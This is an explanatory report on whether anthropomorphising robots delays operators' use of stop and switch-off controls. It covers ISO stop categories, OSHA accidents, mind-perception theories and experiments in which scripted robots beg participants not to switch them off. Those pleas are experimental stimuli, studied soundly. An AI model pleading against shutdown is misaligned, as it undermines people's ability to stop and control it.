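# Anthropomorphism of robots and how operators use stop controls

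## Stop controls, operators and what anthropomorphism means

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a will, to something that is not human. People do this with robots, and researchers want to know whether it affects operators' decisions to stop them. For example, a worker beside a robot arm might see it swing wider than usual and have to decide whether to press the stop button. Pressing it will hold up production for a few minutes. Letting the arm run will probably do no harm, but it might crush the worker's hand. A worker who half believes that the arm knows what it is doing, or that it would rather keep going, might press the button later or not at all.

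This report is about what the operator does, since even a perfectly reliable stop button doesn't help until someone presses it. Whether the arm then halts is a separate question, which engineers call functional safety, meaning the reliability of the circuits and software behind a safety control.

The worker in the example is an operator. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an operator as the person whose task is to start, monitor and stop a robot, and the OPC Foundation repeats that definition in its own robot specification. In the second part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, operators are working adults in places that the public cannot freely enter. Research on anthropomorphism covers more people, including soldiers who drive bomb-disposal robots and students who meet a robot for the first time in a laboratory. Here, "operator"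 therefore means anyone responsible for running, supervising or stopping a robot.

### The controls

The red button is an emergency stop, a control that a person uses to halt a machine when there is danger. The basic reference is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which covers nearly all machines except hand-held ones. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. It must work at all times and override every other function of the machine, except protective ones such as the release of trapped people. After someone presses the button, the stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

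Designers must also build the emergency stop so that a decision to use it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker should not have to hesitate over whether a sudden halt will drop the load or wreck the next machine along the line, because the designers have already considered those effects. But designers can only deal with the effects they foresee, and an ordinary risk assessment would not list the effect imagined by a worker who feels that the stop does something to the robot.

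A protective stop is a halt that the safety system triggers itself, for example when someone steps through a light curtain (a row of light beams across an entrance) or into the field of a laser scanner. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a large manufacturer of robot arms, calls this a "safeguard stop". Nobody has to decide to stop the robot, so how a person thinks of the robot cannot delay the halt. Some installations also resume automatically once the area is clear, without anyone deciding to restart the robot. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, describes an accident of this type. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signaled the robot to proceed, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

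Safety engineers rely more on automatic stops than on the emergency stop button. ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it in place of guards and other safeguards. The default reliability grades for robot installations are also higher for protective stops, which must reach grade d, the second-highest, while emergency stops need only reach grade c, according to a table from the 2025 standard reproduced by the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. So where the safeguards work as planned, preventing an injury should rarely depend on whether an operator hesitates to press the button. Hesitation matters most where the automatic protection does not cover the hazard or has failed.

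An enabling device is a switch that a person must hold for the robot to move. It usually sits on the teach pendant, the portable panel a programmer uses to guide the arm through its task, often from within the arm's reach. The modern version has three positions, and the robot can move only when the switch is in the middle one. It stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes the switch all the way, which are both common reflexes when a person is frightened. Universal Robots says that the 2025 standard makes the device compulsory, where it had been optional for certain cobots (collaborative industrial robots, which share a workspace with people). Unlike a stop button, which leaves the robot running until someone presses it, an enabling device lets the robot run only while someone keeps a steady grip. This helps when a programmer panics, but it does less when the programmer is calm but reluctant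 to stop the robot, and keeps holding the switch while deciding.

An ordinary power switch turns a machine on and off and does not have to meet the requirements for an emergency stop. It can also be a hazard. In another accident that OSHA describes, a worker tripped the power switch by mistake while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA lists a badly placed switch and a failure to lock off the energy supply during the repair among the possible causes. In most experiments on switching off robots, participants were given this ordinary kind of switch.

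Stops also differ in what happens to the motors. Machine safety distinguishes three stop categories.

| Category | What the robot does | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and every joint brakes as fast as it can | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | The arm comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm comes to a controlled halt and holds its position with the power still on | Protective stop |

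The arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns, but in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it stands still. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. A category 2 stop keeps the power on, which OSHA notes allows a quicker return to work and puts less wear on the hardware.

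The categories matter for the psychology because they affect how long a stop delays work. After an emergency stop, ISO's *Safety of machinery* requires the operating instructions to include an inspection of the machine before anyone resets it. A worker may put off pressing the button only because they dread that delay, not out of concern for the robot. Researchers must rule this out before they attribute slow stopping to anthropomorphism.

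### What the operator decides

Anthropomorphism could affect five decisions, and they do not all involve the red button.

- Whether to stop the robot at all. This is harder to judge beside a cobot than beside a fenced robot, because some cobot applications permit contact between arm and worker as long as the forces stay low. The worker has to tell a normal nudge from the start of something worse.
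- When to stop it. At 250 millimetres per second, the top speed for programming by hand, an arm travels half a metre during two seconds of hesitation. In automatic operation it may go a good deal faster.
- Whether to restart it after a stop. OSHA warns that employers, and sometimes workers themselves, push to resume quickly, and that people in a hurry overlook safety steps and the position of colleagues.
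- Whether to take over from it. On robots built to the 2025 standard only one source at a time can command motion, and Universal Robots says the person with the teach pendant can always reclaim control from an outside computer. Somebody still has to choose to do so.
- Whether to send it into danger, for instance towards a suspected bomb. Here the robot is working properly and no stop control comes into play. The operator weighs the loss of the machine against the risk to people.

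The effect could go either way in each case. An operator who sees the robot as something that can suffer might be slow to stop it, but quick to stop it when the robot itself is about to come to harm. An operator who believes it has good sense might leave it running too long. The same behaviour can also have more ordinary causes. OSHA says the most common human error in programming and maintenance is over-familiarity, where workers know an installation so well that they put themselves in a hazardous position. This doesn't require attributing a mind to the machine, since people can also be over-familiar with a conveyor belt.

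Appearance can also mislead more directly. OSHA points out that even small robots that look harmless may do very dangerous work. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only a complete application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is gentle with a rubber gripper can injure someone when fitted with a blade, however friendly its casing looks.

### Attribution and design

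The word "anthropomorphism" has two uses in robotics, and the difference matters for almost every experiment on the subject. Engineers often use it for a property of the robot, such as a face, a voice, a name or lifelike movement, while psychologists use it for a response in the person looking at the robot. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert (2023) urged researchers to keep "anthropomorphism" for people's attribution of human qualities to a robot and to call the features that invite it "anthropomorphic design". Their example of the confusion is "kinetic anthropomorphism", which can mean either a robot's humanlike movement or the human likeness people see in that movement. Similarly, a name the manufacturer prints on the casing is part of the design, but a name the night shift gives a robot arm is evidence of how those workers see it.

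Suppose a laboratory tests whether humanlike robots are harder to stop. Half of the participants work beside an arm with a face on a small screen, the other half work beside the same arm without the screen, and both groups press the stop button equally fast. This result could have at least three explanations. Both groups may have seen only a machine, despite the face. Both may have seen intention in the arm's movements, whether or not it had a face. Or the face may have led people to attribute a mind to the arm without changing how quickly they pressed the button. Only the third explanation would mean that attributing a mind to a robot does not affect stopping, and comparing the two designs cannot show which explanation is correct.

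The same confusion can mislead a factory safety manager. The manager may see a bare grey arm with no face or voice and rule out anthropomorphism without considering how the crew sees the robot. Some scholars think people are born with a tendency to anthropomorphize almost anything, whatever it looks like. Others think anthropomorphizing takes effort and fades.

The gap between the two senses widens over time. The features that an engineer builds into a robot stay the same, while the attributions of the people around it may grow or shrink. Bhatti and Robert cite studies in which people stopped treating humanoid robots as humanlike after a while, which they say may be because the novelty wears off or because keeping up the attribution is tiring. They also allow that experience may lead people to see a robot as more humanlike. Culture, age and the kind of organisation may also change the result.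 Operators may spend years beside the same machine, so a participant who met the robot twenty minutes ago is a poor stand-in for them, and it is hard to say whether such a participant would anthropomorphise it more or less than an operator would.

### Measuring what people attribute

If design does not reveal attribution, researchers have to measure it separately, usually by asking people. The most common instrument is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Its five scales measure anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Each scale consists of pairs of opposed words, and respondents rate the robot on five steps between the two words. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs, including machinelike to humanlike and unconscious to conscious, and its score is the average of the five ratings.

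The scale has a weakness that follows from its ambiguous name. One of its items runs from "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly", and a respondent can give a robot arm the top score for elegance without attributing any human qualities to it. A higher score may therefore mean only that people noticed the design. The perceived safety scale measures how anxious or calm respondents feel, so a dangerous robot can still score well on it.

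The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, measures attitudes towards robots in general. People agree or disagree with fourteen statements about dealing with robots, robots' influence on society, and the idea of robots with emotions. Researchers often hand it out before the experiment to check whether participants who hesitate had different attitudes from the start. Its scores can't replace a measure of anthropomorphism, because a person may dislike robots for seeming to have minds or like them as good tools.

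Neither questionnaire records what a person does with a stop control. When the Godspeed items come after the event, participants who have just hesitated over a switch may call the robot humanlike because that would explain their hesitation. People can also treat a robot as a social being by reflex without believing, on reflection, that it is one. Bhatti and Robert call the reflexive form mindless anthropomorphism and the reflective form mindful anthropomorphism, and complain that most research does not distinguish them. A questionnaire gives people time to reflect, so it may well miss the mindless form, which would matter most in an emergency.

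### Switching off and emergency stopping

Switching off a robot means ending its operation when there is no danger. Typically, an experimenter tells the participant that the session is over and asks them to turn the robot off. A half-minute delay harms nobody, so the participant can wonder what the robot would want, wait for it to finish a sentence, or ask whether the instruction was serious. ISO defines an emergency as a hazardous situation that somebody must urgently end or avert. In an emergency, the person at the button has a strong reason to act, very little time, and, in a workplace, usually some training.

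The best-known experiments on anthropomorphism and stopping study people switching a robot off. They usually measure hesitation time, the interval between an instruction or a robot's plea and the person's action on the control. A long hesitation shows that something about the robot or the situation made people pause, but they might not have paused if a colleague's arm had been caught in the machine. Hesitation times from a quiet laboratory cannot show whether danger would override people's reluctance or whether a habit of deferring to the robot would still delay the stop by a critical half second.

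The robots also differ. The first part of ISO's *Robotics*, which has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, excludes military, healthcare and consumer robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public. The small talking humanoids used in many laboratory studies are much more like these excluded robots than like a welding arm. Of the three stops, the normal stop is the most similar to switching a robot off, and accidents seldom depend on how quickly someone performs it.

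Still, the two situations overlap somewhat. ISO's definition of the emergency stop covers damage to machinery and to work in progress as well as hazards to people. A worker may have to halt an arm that is only scratching car doors or straining its own gearbox, when nobody is in danger and there are a few moments to think. Operators also usually have time to think when restarting a robot after a stop or deciding whether to send one somewhere it may not come back from. The switch-off experiments are a better guide to these decisions than to the decision at the bench, where the arm is already coming round again.

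## Why people attribute minds to robots and how that could change a decision to stop one

An operator may be slow to stop a robot because they feel sorry for it or because they assume it knows what it is doing. Psychologists have several theories of why people respond to machines in these ways, and their theories lead to different predictions about what happens when someone goes to stop one.

### When people see a mind in a machine

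People anthropomorphize some things and not others, and the same person may do it one day and not the next. *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain this. The first is knowledge. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it looks or moves like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict what is going on, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating a machine as having intentions gives people a way to guess its next move. The third is the wish for company, and lonely people are more likely to see pets and gadgets as humanlike.

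The wish to predict a robot's behavior matters most for stop controls, because operators often reach for them when a robot has done something unexpected. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether people see more of a mind in unpredictable machines. They first asked 49 students about their computers. Students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Other factors, such as how long the students had owned their computers, could explain this correlation, so the researchers then ran experiments.

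In one experiment, 32 people read about thirty robotic gadgets, including a furry alarm clock that runs away from its owner or jumps on top of them when they press snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which response it gave, and others read that it might do either. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher for having a mind, free will, consciousness and emotions, with an average of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.69 for the predictable ones. In another experiment, 55 museum visitors put yes-or-no questions to what they took to be the operating system of Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, and received random answers. Visitors who got an even mix of yes and no attributed more of a mind to Asimo than visitors who got mostly one answer, although the difference from the mostly-yes group alone was not statistically significant.

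Wanting to predict what a robot will do can also lead people to attribute a mind to it. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people videos of a household robot and offered some of them a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next. Those offered money rated the robot an average of 2.20 out of 7 for humanlike mental states, compared with 1.65 for the rest. A worker beside a robot arm has more at stake in predicting its next move.

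The theory therefore implies that a robot will seem most like a creature with a will of its own when it is misbehaving, which is also when somebody may have to stop it. The effect may be small, since even the unpredictable machines scored near the bottom of the scale. Experience should weaken it further. Waytz and colleagues point out that the wish to make sense of a machine leads people to anthropomorphize only if no better explanation comes to mind. A technician who knows that a worn joint makes the arm overshoot doesn't need to explain it by giving the arm intentions. The problem should be greater with a new employee working alone at night.

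### Social responses without belief

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people automatically apply the rules of human conduct to computers and other media, whatever they believe about the machines. This is the "media equation", meaning that media equal real life. *The Media Equation*, a textbook chapter by Griffin, describes how they tested it by taking an established finding about how people treat each other and repeating the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people. For example, people like those who praise them even when the praise is undeserved, and Nass found that they also preferred computers that praised them at random. Nass and colleagues also found that users evaluated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked them to than when a different computer did.

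Users don't think they apply social rules to computers, and they don't think it would be reasonable to do so. Reeves and Nass argued that they do it anyway because the human brain evolved when anything that behaved socially was a person, so it has no separate way of handling machines that do. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, therefore rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. They argued that people apply social rules mindlessly, without attributing human traits to the computer. Bhatti and Robert would call that reflex mindless anthropomorphism, so the disagreement is partly about words.

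The media equation predicts that people will hesitate to switch off a robot that pleads with them, because refusing a request without an excuse is rude. Their beliefs about robot minds should make little difference. A silent robot should cause less hesitation, even if people consider it highly intelligent. People can overrule the reflex by reminding themselves that the robot is a machine, but Griffin notes that this takes effort, like repeating "it's only a movie" during a horror film. Someone in an emergency has little attention to spare for that.

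Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, doubt that these responses are automatic, because so many people don't show them. In one study, 97% of the children and teenagers who took part returned a robot's greeting and shook its hand. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% of people returned a different robot's greeting, and in a laboratory only 40% answered a robotic wheelchair. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the robots and settings differed, but an automatic response would be unlikely to vary this much.

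Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot the way they treat a puppet. A Kermit puppet is a piece of cloth, a likeness of a frog, and a character for the audience to imagine. People talk to Kermit while knowing that he is made of cloth. A robot likewise consists of machinery, a likeness and a character, and people quickly shift their attention among the three. In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a robot brings water to three Danish adults and calls out "Cheers!" in English. A woman raises her glass and answers. Moments later she is talking to her friends in Danish in front of the robot, which would be very impolite if it were a person.

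On this view, a person who hesitates at the switch is playing along with the character. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, know that its behaviour stops when they use the off switch on the back of its neck, and they can drop the pretence whenever something real is at stake. Clark and Fischer imagine a bystander, Amy, who sees a forklift injure a man's arm. She would run to help him and call an ambulance, but if the forklift hit the robot Asimo, she would take her time and then contact its owner. Their paper does not test this experimentally, but the view clearly predicts that reluctance to switch off a talking robot should disappear when a colleague is in danger. The media equation is less reassuring, since a reflex may act before the person has considered the danger.

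The theory also covers only robots that somebody presents as characters. A welding arm is not one, but it could become one if the crew names it and jokes about its moods.

### What people say they believe

When surveys ask people whether robots have minds, the answers depend heavily on how people understand the question. Clark and Fischer discuss a 2012 study in which Peter Kahn and colleagues let 90 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, spend fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. 60% said yes to "Does Robovie have feelings?", and 89% said yes to "Can a person sell Robovie?" When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not commit themselves. One participant called the robot "half living, half not".

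Many of these children must have said both that Robovie has feelings and that a person may sell it. Clark and Fischer think the name "Robovie" caused the confusion, because it can mean either the character, which has feelings, or the machine, which is for sale. If so, the 60% can't be read as the share of children who thought the hardware in front of them could suffer.

Adults seem more sceptical when researchers ask a precise question. Waytz and colleagues told participants in the gadget experiment to take the questions literally rather than figuratively, and the average answers stayed around 2 out of 7. The participants were a small group from one university, and they read about the products instead of encountering them in person. Both sets of answers also predate today's conversational AI, so neither reliably shows how many adults would now say that a robot or an AI system has feelings.

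Even an up-to-date survey figure might not predict whether people will turn a robot off. Clark and Fischer cite a study of an online forum where Aibo's owners described the robot dog as a pal or part of the family. Three quarters of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". Someone who firmly answers no when asked whether Aibo is conscious could still feel bad about turning it off. Another person might answer yes but turn it off every evening because they think of being off as sleep.

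### Feeling and planning

The kind of mind people attribute to a robot also matters. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed web surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single question, such as which character was more able to feel pain. The researchers found two groups of abilities that went together across the characters. They called these "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, desire and consciousness, and "agency", which included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated the robot low on experience and moderate on agency.

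The surveys also asked for moral judgements. People's answers about which character they would find more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and only weakly with agency (0.26). Judgements about which character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated mainly with agency (0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). Wanting to save a character from destruction correlated with both.

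This suggests that people will be more reluctant to stop a robot they think can feel than one they think can only plan. A typical robot scores low on experience, the capacity to feel, so something such as a whimper or a plea would have to raise that score. People would also have to regard switching the robot off as harm, which may depend on whether they expect it to restart unchanged. The evidence is indirect. The correlations come from comparing thirteen very different beings, only one of them a robot, and they don't show that making a given robot seem more able to feel would make anyone slower to stop it.

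Why people attribute a mind to something may affect which kind of mind they see in it. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) contrasts how people treat friends, whose company they seek, with how they treat enemies, whose actions they monitor and try to anticipate. An operator watching an erratic robot arm is closer to the second situation, and probably wants to know what the arm is about to do and has little interest in how it feels. A soldier who has worked with the same bomb-disposal robot for a year may well think of it more as a companion.

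### The sympathy explanation

According to the sympathy explanation, people delay or refuse to stop a robot because they feel that it could suffer or has a will of its own. The full chain has four steps:

1. Something about the robot or the situation leads the person to attribute experience to it, for instance fear or a wish to carry on.
2. The person sees the stop as something bad that happens to the robot.
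3. The thought of causing it makes the person uncomfortable.
4. The discomfort competes with the reason for stopping, so the person waits, asks whether it is really necessary, or refuses.

Someone who thinks a robot has feelings may still stop it without hesitating. They may believe that switching it off is painless, or they may feel awful about it but press the button at once because the experimenter asked them to.

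There is reasonable evidence that people can feel pity for a robot. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, who showed adults one of two videos of Pleo, a small dinosaur robot. In one video a man fed and stroked it. In the other he punched it, choked it and banged its head on a table. Viewers of the violent video had stronger physical signs of arousal and reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man. Nobody in the study had a control to press, so it did not test whether pity would change a decision to stop a robot.

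The experiment also shows why sympathy need not make people slower to stop a robot. The viewers' pity gave them a reason to want the scene to end, and they would presumably have pressed a stop button early if they had had one. Similarly, if a factory robot's arm is grinding against a jammed part and its gearbox squeals, an operator who hears something like pain may stop the arm sooner than one who hears only a noise. Stopping too early is usually safer for people than stopping too late, unless the operator is so eager to help that they reach in before the arm has stopped moving.

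### The trust explanation

On the trust explanation, people intervene late or not at all because a humanlike robot seems competent. These operators have no wish to spare the robot anything:

1. The robot's speech, gaze or smooth movement leads the person to attribute agency to it, such as planning, memory or awareness of its surroundings.
2. The person expects it to notice problems and correct them.
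3. They watch it less closely, or they take an odd movement for part of its plan.
4. They recognise the danger late, and so they stop the robot late.

An operator held back by sympathy knows they ought to press the stop button but finds it hard. Trust can delay a stop without this hesitation, because the operator sees no need to press the button. They might honestly say afterwards that they acted as soon as they realised something was wrong. Researchers need to start timing when the fault begins, because they will miss most of the delay caused by trust if they start when the robot makes a plea or an experimenter gives an instruction.

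Some findings support the first two steps. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which Vijay Chidambaram and colleagues gave a robot different combinations of humanlike cues, including gaze, gestures and vocal expression. In general, the more cues the robot used, the more competent people judged it to be and the more often they followed its advice. Fischer found that people who hear a robot produce complicated sentences expect it to understand complicated instructions, which it may not. In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphizing something makes it seem more predictable and easier to understand. An operator could feel that a robot is predictable without being any better at predicting it.

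However, a machine that seems to have a mind doesn't always seem competent. In the gadget experiment, participants attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets and rated them as less efficient. People may well say that a printer has a mind of its own because they don't trust it. The trust explanation therefore holds only if people think the robot's mind is capable, and a robot that visibly misbehaves should lose their trust even as it seems more wilful.

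Trust in a robot is often justified. If the robot corrects its own errors nearly every time, an operator who leaves it alone is behaving sensibly. Trust is a safety problem only when the operator relies on the robot more than its reliability warrants, which is called overtrust.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A sympathetic operator might be helped by learning that the robot loses nothing when it stops, or by a robot that doesn't talk about its feelings. Neither would do much for an operator who trusts the robot too much but never thought it had feelings. That operator needs to see where the robot fails, and perhaps a task that keeps them watching it. Showing the robot's failures to a sympathetic operator could backfire if they start to feel sorry for it.

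### Explanations that need no attributed mind

People may also be slow to switch a robot off even if they don't see a mind in it. Four other causes of delay are hard to avoid in a laboratory. The robot's plea may surprise the participant, who needs a moment to take it in. The instruction to switch the robot off may be ambiguous once the robot objects, because the participant wonders whether the objection is part of the task. The participant may worry about breaking someone else's expensive machine. Or they may want to please the experimenter, who has evidently put effort into making the robot talk.

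An operator could also be slower to use the stop control simply because the robot's face is interesting to look at. Griffin describes a media equation experiment in which Reeves had viewers watch forty short clips of people talking and press a button whenever they heard a tone. The more absorbed viewers were in the person on the screen, the longer they took to press.

All these explanations predict a delay, so researchers can't tell which is correct just by finding that operators hesitate longer. They have to vary one factor at a time and see whether the delay changes with it.

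| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Whether participants believe the robot will lose its memories when it goes off | They wait longer when it has something to lose |
| Trust | Whether participants have seen the robot make mistakes | They step in sooner after seeing mistakes |
| Social rules | Whether the robot makes a polite request | A request causes a delay even among people who attribute no feelings to the robot |
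| Surprise | Whether participants know in advance what the robot will say | The delay shrinks when they know, and a sudden meaningless noise causes a similar one |
| Ambiguous instruction | Whether the experimenter says beforehand that the instruction stands even if the robot objects | The delay disappears after the clear instruction |
| Fear of breaking equipment | The price participants hear, and whether a sudden stop can do damage | The delay grows with the price, even for a machine without a face or voice |
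| Politeness towards the experimenter | Whether the experimenter is watching, or says that they built the robot | The delay depends on the experimenter and hardly at all on the robot |
| Attention | Whether people must respond to a signal unrelated to the robot | They are late for that signal as well |

Some of these tests do not isolate a single cause. Warning participants that the robot may object could reduce their sympathy as well as the ambiguity, because they might conclude that somebody scripted the objection. If people stop the grinding arm early but are slow to switch it off when it is running well, sympathy explains this better than trust, since a trusting operator would be slow both times. Concern for an expensive machine explains it equally well, however, and only changing the machine's price would distinguish that concern from sympathy.

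Participants could also delay stopping a robot because they trust what it says. A participant who hears "I am still saving your data" may wait because the robot seems to have useful information. If participants wait just as long after "please, I don't want to go", useful information is not the reason. Researchers would therefore learn more by comparing the two pleas than by comparing either one with silence.

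Politeness towards people is the hardest explanation to rule out when someone hesitates to switch off a robot, because there are usually people behind the robot. Griffin reports a study by Nass in which users treated the computer, not its programmers, as the source of what they read on the screen. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction but told some they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. A switch-off experiment could use the same design. Many laboratory robots are Wizard of Oz set-ups, in which a hidden person controls what the robot says and does, and Clark and Fischer note that participants sometimes suspect this and are often right. The experiment would have to allow for these suspicions, because participants who hesitate for this reason are being considerate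 to the hidden person. Researchers can ask about suspicions afterwards and check whether the delay remains among participants who had none.

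## Experiments in which a robot asks not to be switched off

Since 2007, researchers have run a small series of experiments in which a robot asks a person not to switch it off. A volunteer spends a few minutes on a game or a simple task with a small talking robot. When it is time to turn the robot off, it objects. The researchers record whether the volunteer switches it off and how long that takes. The robot's words are scripted, and a hidden experimenter decides when it speaks.

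### How the experiments worked

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues used the iCat, a robot 38 centimetres tall with a moving face. Each participant worked with it for eight minutes to solve the code-breaking game Mastermind. The researchers varied how intelligent the robot seemed, by having it make good or poor suggestions, and how agreeable it was. In WGBH's *no mercy for robots experiment tests how humans relate to machines* (2013), Bartneck recalled that the agreeable version would ask, "Oh, could I possibly make a suggestion now?", while the disagreeable version would announce, "It's my turn now. Do this!"

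Participants had read beforehand that the game would help to develop the robot's personality, and that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards with a dial, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, all four versions of the iCat began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The robot's speech slowed as the participant turned the dial, and sped up again if they turned it back. The effect imitates a scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL. The experimenter did not press anyone to obey, so participants could have left the robot on.

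Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, let people choose whether to switch off a robot instead of ordering them to do it. Participants planned a week of activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then answered its questions about their preferences, such as pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of the participants. If they chose pizza, it told them it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. It stuck to the task with the other half and replied, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue."

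After about ten minutes, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For 43 of the 85 participants, Nao then cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again", while for the other 42 it stayed silent. This is the only one of the experiments known to compare a robot that pleads with one that doesn't.

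Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, again used a direct order, telling 106 students in Hungary before the task began to turn Nao off when they had finished. In one group, the student and the robot each had a path to follow across a board and needed the other's permission for every step. In a second group, the student supervised the robot, so only Nao moved and only the student gave permission. Students in the third group only described a route to the robot. As each student went to turn it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The experimenter was in the same room, behind a partition.

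| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues | Őrsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 38 | 85 | 106 |
| Instruction | Switch the robot off | Switch it off "if you would like to" | Switch the robot off after the task |
| Stated consequence | Memory and personality erased forever | None | None |
| Who heard a plea | Everyone | 43 people | Everyone |
| Did not switch it off | Nobody | 13 of 43 with a plea, 1 of 42 without | 35 at first, nobody in the end |
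| Average hesitation time | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds, depending on the robot's behaviour | 10.0 seconds with a plea, 4.7 without | 19.6 seconds |
| Timing starts | At the order, before the plea | After the plea, or after the announcement if there was no plea | After the plea |
| Timing ends | When the dial reaches "off" | At the first attempt to switch off | At the start of the press, or when the person tells the experimenter that they don't want to or are unsure |

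### How many people left the robot on

In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 30.2% of the people who heard the plea left Nao on, compared with 2.4% of those who didn't. The difference is 27.9 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 42 points. This simple formula is unreliable when one of the groups has only a single case. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives nearly the same interval, 13 to 43 points. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the plea is very likely the cause of the difference. Its size is much less certain. The plea might sway one person in eight or two in five.

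The experimenter had only said that participants could switch the robot off, so those who left it on did not disobey anyone. Participants interpreted this statement differently, and their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Someone who took it as a free choice needed little reason to leave the robot on, so a plea would have been enough.

Őrsi and colleagues counted almost the same proportion of students as giving in, 35 of 106, or 33% (95% confidence interval 25% to 42%), even though these students had a direct order to switch the robot off. The two figures measure different things, though, because the 35 include students who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, which is not a refusal. The experimenter told the unsure students that switching Nao off was safe and would not damage it, and according to the paper every student then did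 so.

Őrsi's doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), describes the same people differently, as having left the robot on and reported that they were done. The joint paper's description is more detailed, and if it is right, the 33% is best read as the share of people whom the plea stopped for the moment. Even that reading assumes that the plea was the reason they stopped. The study had no group that heard no plea, so nobody can tell how many students would have turned to the experimenter anyway, perhaps because they were nervous about handling a robot for the first time.

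All 38 people in the iCat experiment switched the robot off, although they had the worst consequence to consider. With a sample that small, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 9%, but it is unlikely to be near 30%. If the joint paper is right, all 144 people who were directly ordered to switch the robot off in these two experiments eventually did so. The people who left a robot on for good had the experimenter's permission. This is reassuring evidence that people will stop a robot when told to, but it doesn't show how long they will take.

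### How long people hesitated

Bartneck and colleagues reported the longest average delay, 34.5 seconds, for the intelligent, agreeable iCat. The average was 17.7 seconds for the unintelligent, agreeable version, 15.3 for the intelligent, disagreeable one, and 11.8 for the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Intelligence and agreeableness both had statistically significant effects, though the effect of intelligence was only just significant (p = 0.048).

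The researchers had to drop 11 of their 49 participants, seven of them because a software error had given them the same puzzle repeatedly. That left only eight people with each intelligent robot and eleven with each unintelligent one. The highest and lowest group averages differ by 22.7 seconds, but because people varied so much, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 42 seconds. The researchers asked readers to treat the results "with great care".

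The timing also makes these delays look longer than those in the later experiments. The clock started when the experimenter gave the order, so it ran while the iCat begged. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, which leaves most of the time for listening, thinking and talking back. In a video described by WGBH, one woman tells the robot, "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" People who let an agreeable iCat finish its sentence, or answered it, would have been recorded as hesitating longer even if they never doubted that they would turn the dial.

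Horstmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting the clock after the plea. They also stopped it at the first attempt to switch Nao off, so that fumbling with the button didn't count. Contrary to their expectation, the friendly robot didn't cause the longest delays.

| Earlier conversation | Average delay after a plea | Average delay without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and personal | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
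| Impersonal | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The plea delayed the switch-off by about ten seconds after an impersonal conversation and by only about one second after a friendly one. The 14.4-second average has a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few people must have waited a very long time while others acted quickly. The figures also leave out everyone who left the robot on, the people the plea affected most.

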